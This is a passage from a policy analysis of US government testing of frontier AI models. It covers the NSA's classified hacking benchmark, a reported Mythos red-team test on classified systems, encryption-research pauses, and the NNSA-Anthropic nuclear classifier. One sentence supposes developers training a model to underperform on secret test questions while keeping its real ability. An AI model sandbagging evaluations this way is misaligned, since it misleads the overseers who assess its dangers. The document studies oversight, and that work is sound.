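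The NSA's website lists the renamed office under the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where Nakasone put it, but it may not stay there. In September General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, began to reorganise the agency into five "mission centers", one of them for AI. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was unclear.

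### What the tests reportedly found

The NSA has not published results comparable to the British institute's scores. Public information about its testing comes from a senator, unnamed officials and journalists.

On 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing of the Senate Banking Committee that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said General Rudd had told him this.

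Twelve days later a US official gave a more cautious account to Ben Finley of the Associated Press. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, under Anthropic's programme for sharing the model with selected organisations. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that the official also described the work as a red-team test rather than an outside breach. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

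The two accounts differ on the point that matters most to a defender. Finding a flaw is an early step in an attack, and an intruder still has to exploit it and get past any protections behind it. Warner may have compressed a careful briefing into one alarming sentence, or the official may have wanted to reassure people. Neither said how many systems were involved, what access Mythos had at the start or what help it got from people. Classified networks are usually cut off from the internet, so a model that starts inside one doesn't have to do the difficult work of getting in.

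It is also uncertain how much the result depended on Mythos. That June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They had a reason to say so, since they wanted the government to lift restrictions on the models. If they were right, the test revealed at least as much about the weaknesses of classified systems as about Mythos.

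Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the NSA was experimentally using versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks, and was evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Much the same test can be used to measure the threat from a model and to try it out as a weapon.

### Holding back models and research

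The experts opposed restrictions that the administration had imposed ten days after Trump signed his order, when it directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to comply, but said the government's security concern did not justify the directive. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5. The government later lifted the restrictions, but the episode showed that it could force a company to withdraw a model without using the voluntary framework.

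In an Axios article of 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) alleged that such intervention was more common than the public knew. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than it has disclosed and "occasionally slows" them, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

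If VandeHei is right, the system is voluntary mainly in name. But he named no model, gave no dates and did not explain what "rejected" meant. Officials might have blocked a release or raised a concern that led a company to delay. He attributed the rejections to the administration rather than to the NSA, and "pulled back" could include the June directive, which was already public. His claim that the NSA is the only federal agency able to red-team the leading models is also doubtful, because Commerce had been testing them since 2024.

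VandeHei was more specific about encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. He said that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their AI was progressing faster than expected on problems whose solutions could help break it. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei did not know whether all of them had agreed.

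Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three had. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October and Google's research had almost stopped in November. The NSA was considering further rules that might require people in the AI industry to have a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and might give the agency a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

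Such rules would extend the NSA's role from testing finished models to supervising research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the government's authority in this area, calling encryption "a little bit of special case" because the state has a strong interest in it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and thought the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research.

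Soghoian's objection is strong if other countries are close behind. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A delay could still be worthwhile if defenders used it to replace weak encryption, but they can do so faster if researchers are free to tell them what is weak. The clearance rule could also bar foreign cryptographers at American companies from reading their own work if the government classified it.

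### The argument over secrecy

On the day Trump signed the June order, Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that a company can refuse to give the government access to its model but cannot refuse the label. "The NSA makes that call through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest," he wrote. The order indeed contains no procedure for an appeal. How much harm this does depends on how others respond to the label. The order lets a developer ignore it, but customers, insurers or foreign governments might act on it if they heard about it.

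Another worry was that secret testing would displace public testing. In a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd cited a Wall Street Journal report that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. He asked officials to let CAISI keep publishing results where possible, because researchers and companies learn from them and CAISI had used them to warn people about flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI.

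Any such instruction seems not to have covered every result, because a finding by CAISI and the British institute that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed its American rivals became public in July. A rule that allowed publication of unflattering results about Chinese models but blocked those about American ones would be convenient for the government, but one case is too little to show that such a rule exists.

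The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Liu proposed that research centres that already work for the Department of Defense, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the evaluation standards. These centres have the facilities and experienced staff, and do not depend on money from AI companies. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. She also wanted NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none and a company that gets a powerful model early has an advantage over its competitors.

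The proposal would make errors easier to find without revealing the tests to the public. It would do less to make the checking independent, because the Department of Defense funds these centres and oversees the NSA. A laboratory that relies on the department for its budget may hesitate to tell the NSA, one of the department's most powerful agencies, that its benchmark is poor.

The government has mostly defended the system as voluntary and cooperative, and has said little about why it should be secret. Sacks stressed that it would not delay releases. In December Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". Officials have made some information public, including a joint statement from the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director on the recent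 advances in cryptography, and NSA advice on moving to stronger encryption.

A better argument for secrecy than the ones officials have made in public is that a detailed benchmark could show foreign hackers which of their methods the NSA has noticed and which tasks to hand to a model. Developers who knew the questions could also train a model to do badly on them without much reducing its real ability. But this argument only justifies keeping the contents of the tests secret. The government could publish how many models it has tested, how many it has asked companies to hold back and how a company can dispute a decision without revealing much of use to a foreign spy. The British institute took advice from the NCSC on Zero Energy and still published the results.

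## Why cyber suited testing by government agencies

Hacking appeared on almost every list of dangers that governments drew up for AI testing. Security agencies joined the testing early, and by the end of 2024 the NSA and CISA had both contributed to a civilian institute's tests.

Cyber might have suited testing by government security agencies because the agencies had legal duties in cybersecurity, secret knowledge of attackers and targets, staff with security clearances, established contacts with technology companies, and their own reasons to use AI for hacking or to counter others who did. The rival explanation is that hacking is easy to test, because a computer can check whether a model has broken in.

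### What the agencies brought to testing

The NSA was already responsible for protecting national security systems, and CISA for helping to defend civilian ones, so neither needed a new law to take an interest in AI-enabled attacks. But those duties did not include testing commercial models, and the NSA had had its AI Security Center for thirteen months when Biden gave it that task. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute signed its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic two months before Biden's memorandum of October 2024. A senior official called that memorandum "a formal charter" for the institute, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

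Secret knowledge is a more convincing reason, though the NSA at first wanted it mainly to protect AI models. The agency set up its AI Security Center after an internal study identified the theft and sabotage of models as a major security problem (quoted in Schneier, 2023, *NSA AI Security Center*). Nakasone's promise to use "foreign intelligence insights" was therefore mainly about preventing such attacks. The same insights could help testers choose which hacking skills to measure, but the first public tests did not use them and relied heavily on public hacking contests.

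Clearances matter only when the tests are secret, but then they give the NSA and GCHQ a large advantage over a new office. Both agencies already employ cleared people who understand hacking, while a new office would have to wait for its recruits to be cleared. CISA's backlog of about 250 candidates in September 2026 suggests how slow that can be.

The agencies' contacts with companies only partly explain why cyber suited government testing. Those contacts helped the agencies pass on warnings about flaws, but the Commerce Department, a newcomer, made the agreements that gave government testers access to unreleased American models.

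An agency that hacks has another reason to test models, since it may want to use them. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the first chief AI officer at US Cyber Command, said his command would test and deploy the strongest models available, even Chinese ones if its operators wanted them. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reports that the command was using its first dedicated AI budget to build systems that let operators switch between models. Novotny said the military's purpose is, at some level, to be "less secure and a little bit more dangerous". His command would want to know how well a model hacks even if the model posed no danger to the public. These remarks date from 2026, so they are weak evidence of why officials chose to test hacking in 2023.

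### Hacking is easy to score

In a capture-the-flag test, a computer can check whether the model has found the hidden string, so testers can repeat the task hundreds of times without asking an expert to mark each attempt. This helps to explain why organisations with few of the agencies' advantages, including AI companies and a British institute that had only just hired its staff, could also test for hacking.

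Ease of scoring also explains why the joint British and American tests of 2024 left out phishing, which only human readers can score properly. The agencies knew at least as much about phishing as about exploits, and could have used the same cleared staff and company contacts to test both. If they had chosen tests based on what they knew, phishing should have been a high priority.

Ease of scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because many harmless skills are just as easy to score. Biden told Commerce's institute to develop or recommend benchmarks for mathematics, programming and general reasoning, but he did not ask a security agency to run secret mathematics tests. Officials had to think a skill dangerous before they would ask the NSA to measure it. (By late 2026 the NSA was taking an interest in mathematics as well, because of what AI might do to encryption.)

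### The deadlines of October 2024

Biden's memorandum allows a rough comparison between types of danger, because he set separate deadlines for classified work on each.

| Subject | Task | Who was responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Build classified tests | NSA | 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Build classified and unclassified tests | Department of Energy | 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Complete the first evaluations of a model | Department of Energy | 180 days |
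| Chemical and biological | Write a roadmap for classified tests | Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce's institute | 210 days |
| Chemical and biological | Set up a pilot project able to run classified tests | Department of Energy | 270 days |

Biden gave agencies 120 days to develop both cyber and nuclear tests, although nuclear tests are much harder to score. A computer can check whether a model has found a hidden string in a cyber test, but somebody who knows how bombs work has to judge whether a model's advice on building one is correct. The wording was slightly softer for the nuclear tests, which the Department of Energy "shall seek to develop", than for the cyber tests, which the NSA "shall develop". Biden also told the department to create automated nuclear tests and keep them up to date, so the drafters evidently thought that experts could turn some of their judgement into questions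 a computer can mark.

For both cyber and nuclear threats, a single agency already had secret knowledge, cleared experts and suitable facilities. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, was mainly responsible for the Department of Energy's part of the work. For chemical and biological threats, however, Biden assigned the testing roadmap to three bodies and told them to consult the Department of Defense and others. They had to settle the scope and priority of the tests before anyone built them.

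They also had to make sure nobody "misconstrued" the tests as "offensive capability development". International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, so if a secret government laboratory checked whether an AI's instructions for making a pathogen worked, another country could reasonably suspect a weapons programme. The NSA had less of this problem because the United States openly has a military command for offensive cyber operations. This is another reason cyber suited secret testing, and it depends more on the law than on staff expertise.

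The comparison is limited because deadlines reflect what White House officials thought feasible or urgent, and because the NNSA had already been testing a model since April. Both of the faster cases also involved secret knowledge, cleared staff and facilities, so it is unclear from the deadlines which of these mattered most.

The delay applied only to classified work. Biden wanted the Commerce Department's institute to run unclassified tests covering cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons on the same timetable. The British institute had paired the same subjects by February 2024. Government testers were therefore about as easy to find for biology as for hacking, as long as the tests did not have to be secret.

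### Nuclear testing with Anthropic

The NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, six months before Biden's memorandum, trying to get the model to reveal information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment. The pilot later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

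Anthropic needed the government more for testing nuclear risks than for testing hacking. A company can hire skilled hackers, buy the software they attack and publish much of what they find. It cannot do the same with nuclear weapons, because the details needed to check a model's answers are secret by law. Anthropic wrote that this made the nuclear risk hard for a private company to evaluate on its own. Classified knowledge was close to essential for the nuclear tests. It also helped with cyber tests, but testers could at first do without it.

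The case also suggests that agencies did not need long-standing contacts with AI companies. Anthropic and the NNSA seem to have formed their partnership for the nuclear work, and Anthropic used its existing arrangement with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use. The company also had commercial reasons to cooperate, having launched a partnership to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies a week before it announced the nuclear work.

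After a year of red-teaming, the partners built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. They did it in four steps:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons, and kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. The company generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. This avoided handing real users' conversations to the government.
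4. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

Biden's memorandum left open how an agency can warn a company about a danger without telling the company's staff the secret behind it. One answer is the list the NNSA gave Anthropic, which described what to look for but left out the weapons information that explained why. The NSA could do something similar for hacking, although a useful description of a new attack technique may come closer to revealing the technique itself.

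The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Real conversations with Claude are overwhelmingly harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate could mean that most flags are wrong. In use, the classifier flagged innocent conversations about nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East were in the news. Anthropic found that a second system, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless.

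Scoring a model this way takes far more work than checking for a flag, and it still depended on NNSA staff to confirm the labels. The difficulty of scoring may slow testing, but it did not stop the NNSA from testing models on a subject it regarded as its own.

### Which agencies had Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, and only some agencies got access. This allows a second comparison, on the same subject, between agencies with and without access.

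| | NSA | Commerce's institute (CAISI) | CISA | UK intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect networks | Yes | No, it tests and advises | Yes | Yes |
| Own intelligence on foreign hackers | Extensive | None | Little | Extensive |
| Route to AI companies | Contacts with industry | Testing agreements | Contacts with industry | Through UK AISI |
| Own use for hacking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
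| Access in April 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

CISA had a legal duty and company contacts, and Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do, but it still did not get access. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at CISA had slowed its efforts to get the model, though this is plausible given the agency's staff losses and a proposed budget cut of up to $707 million. Its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

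CAISI had the model too, although it conducts no cyberattacks. The NSA and CISA differ in their interest in offensive hacking, but even if Anthropic or the White House favoured agencies that attack, that would not explain CAISI's access. CAISI also had a 2024 agreement with Anthropic and staff whose job was to test models. GCHQ has much the same skills and interests as the NSA, but according to Axios, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the AI Security Institute, which is a civilian testing body like CAISI.

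The NSA's access to Mythos is harder to explain because the Department of Defense was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to develop autonomous weapons. The NSA obtained the model anyway, which suggests that it wanted Mythos badly. In April, though, it was unclear whether the agency was testing the model or using it. Most other organisations with access were searching their own networks for flaws, so having Mythos did not necessarily mean testing it.

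Politics also affected access. In mid-April, agencies were asking the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos, and officials were still discussing terms with the company, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Two months later, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 because of White House restrictions, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). By July, CISA was using Mythos on government code. The gap in access closed within about three months, so it is poor evidence that the agencies differed deeply in how well they suited the work.

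In both comparisons, ease of scoring best explains why cyber tests could start so early and why so many different bodies ran them. Secret knowledge and cleared staff best explain why the White House gave the classified tests to the NSA and the NNSA. Legal duties probably made the choice of agency easier to justify, but CISA had such duties and still did not get early access to Mythos. The NSA's own interest in hacking may have made it keener to run tests. That kind of interest cannot explain the tests at Commerce or the British institute, or those at the NNSA, which did not need a chatbot to design nuclear weapons.

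### From the NSA to OpenAI's board

Paul Nakasone left the NSA in early February 2024, according to heise online's *Former head of NSA and ex-general joins the OpenAI Board of Directors*. He joined OpenAI's board on 13 June and became a member of its Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board on important safety and security decisions. OpenAI (2024) said he would help it protect its supercomputers, model weights and customer data, and understand how AI could improve cyber defence, but did not mention government testing.

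Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, responded to Nakasone's appointment by telling people never to "trust OpenAI or its products". Roytburg (2024) quotes him as saying there was only one reason to appoint a former NSA director. His suspicion has some basis, since Nakasone had led an agency that collects communications on a huge scale and was joining a company with which millions of people share private matters. But the appointment alone does not show that OpenAI gave the NSA any data.

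Nakasone's board seat is also weak evidence that he influenced OpenAI's decision to accept government testing. OpenAI signed its agreement with Commerce's institute less than three months after he arrived, but Anthropic signed the same kind of agreement at the same time without a former NSA director to encourage it. Nakasone may have made OpenAI more comfortable with the security agencies later, but public sources do not show this.

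*NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, June 2026) relayed a press report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were embedded at the NSA. If that is right, the agency and the company were learning from each other directly, through a closer link than a director who attends board meetings. The engineers could explain how to get the best from the model, which would make the NSA's tests more accurate and its operations more effective.

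### An agency that exploits flaws also judges the models

Suppose the NSA tests an unreleased model, and the model finds an unknown flaw in a mail server that both American hospitals and a foreign ministry use. If the agency tells the software's maker, the hospitals can install a patch, but so can the ministry. If the agency keeps quiet, it can read the ministry's email until somebody else finds the flaw and perhaps attacks the hospitals.

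The United States has a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests at stake. An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it for review, and other agencies with an interest can argue for disclosure or secrecy. If they disagree, a board drawn from several departments decides. The NSA provides the secretariat. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the normal outcome unless there is an "overriding interest" in using the flaw, but agreements with outside partners can restrict what the government discloses.

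The procedure covers individual flaws but not the models that find them. The NSA's director decides, without a board vote, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The current director, General Rudd, also heads Cyber Command, which wants the strongest models for its own operations. The review can last up to 30 days, during which companies that run power stations or banks cannot use the model to find flaws in their own systems. Somebody in Rudd's position could benefit from a long review even if the model posed no great danger to the public.

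No public evidence shows that the NSA has delayed a model for this reason. But if the report Ferreira relayed is correct, the conflict is more than theoretical, because the agency was using Mythos for attacks in the same month that Trump made its director the judge of such models.

Biden's memorandum partly addressed this problem by separating safety testing, which assesses how much harm a model could do in the wrong hands, from evaluation for government use, which assesses whether the model suits an agency's own work. The Commerce Department's institute did only safety testing, so its testers had no operations of their own to protect. They also normally handled communication with the developer, so the NSA did not control it.

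This protected Commerce's independence better than the NSA's, because the NSA could do both and nothing in that section of the memorandum required it to keep the two teams apart. For government use, each agency's chief AI officer could also waive some safeguards that would seriously impede critical operations, according to CSIS, but had to review the waivers every year. Biden required the Department of Energy to send the president a yearly assessment of its nuclear tests, including the quality of its methods. He did not require this of the NSA there, so the NSA's results would reach the president mainly through Commerce's annual report. The separation weakened further in 2026, when Trump reduced Commerce to a consulting role.

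Supporters of the NSA can make a good case for its competence. People who break into networks know which skills matter in a real attack, while an agency without that experience might mistake a high contest score for a serious threat. In *After the Flood* (2026), an article written with Jason Healey, Daniel says the NSA's hackers have wanted to disclose some flaws because they considered them too dangerous to keep secret. The NSA's experience of attack is a strong argument for having it help design the tests, but a weaker argument for letting its director make the final decision.

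AI may also give agencies less reason to keep flaws secret. If one model can find a flaw in an afternoon, a rival's model may soon find it too, so a secret flaw loses its value faster and leaves the public at greater risk. But the same models may find far more flaws than a committee can discuss one at a time. Daniel and Healey argue that the coming "flood" requires changes to the process. The government's new clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws, part of a programme called Gold Eagle, might handle some of the work. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought officials had promised too much, though they expected it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

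Foreign companies have an additional reason for doubt. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients that developers outside the United States might cause concern at home if they gave a model to an American signals intelligence agency. A French company, for example, would be handing its most valuable product to an organisation whose job includes spying on foreigners. It would worry less about a civilian tester, so the NSA's leading role may reduce the number of models the government sees.

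### Harms with no security agency behind them

The other main objection is that testing follows the interests of security agencies and neglects harms outside their remit. A chatbot that gives worse advice to people with foreign names can hurt many of them, but the NSA has no secret knowledge of the problem and no reason to want it measured.

Biden's memorandum partly supports this objection. He told the Commerce Department's institute that its voluntary tests should also address discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, "as appropriate". But the tests he set a deadline for covered dangers such as cyberattack and biological weapons, though testers could add other risks. Officials short of time usually do the work that has a deadline. The institute's guidance for developers, due on the same date, did have to cover some harms to society, such as the use of models to harass or impersonate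 people.

The security agenda narrowed in 2026, when Trump's order set up a benchmark for hacking alone. The NSA, which was well suited to assessing that danger, had become the main judge of which models needed special handling. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at biology might not meet its threshold. CAISI could still test for other dangers under its own agreements, but companies may have less reason to give it time with a model before release if they come to see the NSA's benchmark as the test that matters.

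Officials can argue that governments should concentrate on dangers that others cannot measure. Wendin Smith, an official at the NNSA, described her agency's expertise as "uniquely situated" for nuclear tests, and few people would want universities to run them. Researchers outside government can test a chatbot for bias with public data and ordinary access. Ending the NSA's work would not automatically fund more bias testing by outside researchers, since the money and staff come from defence and intelligence budgets.

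That reply is convincing about who should run secret tests, but it leaves open how much a government should spend on each danger. Outside researchers can study bias in a released model, but they rarely get to examine one before release, when the developer can still fix it easily. In 2024 the Commerce Department's institute had early access to models and instructions to consider such harms, so it was the body best placed to test for them before release.
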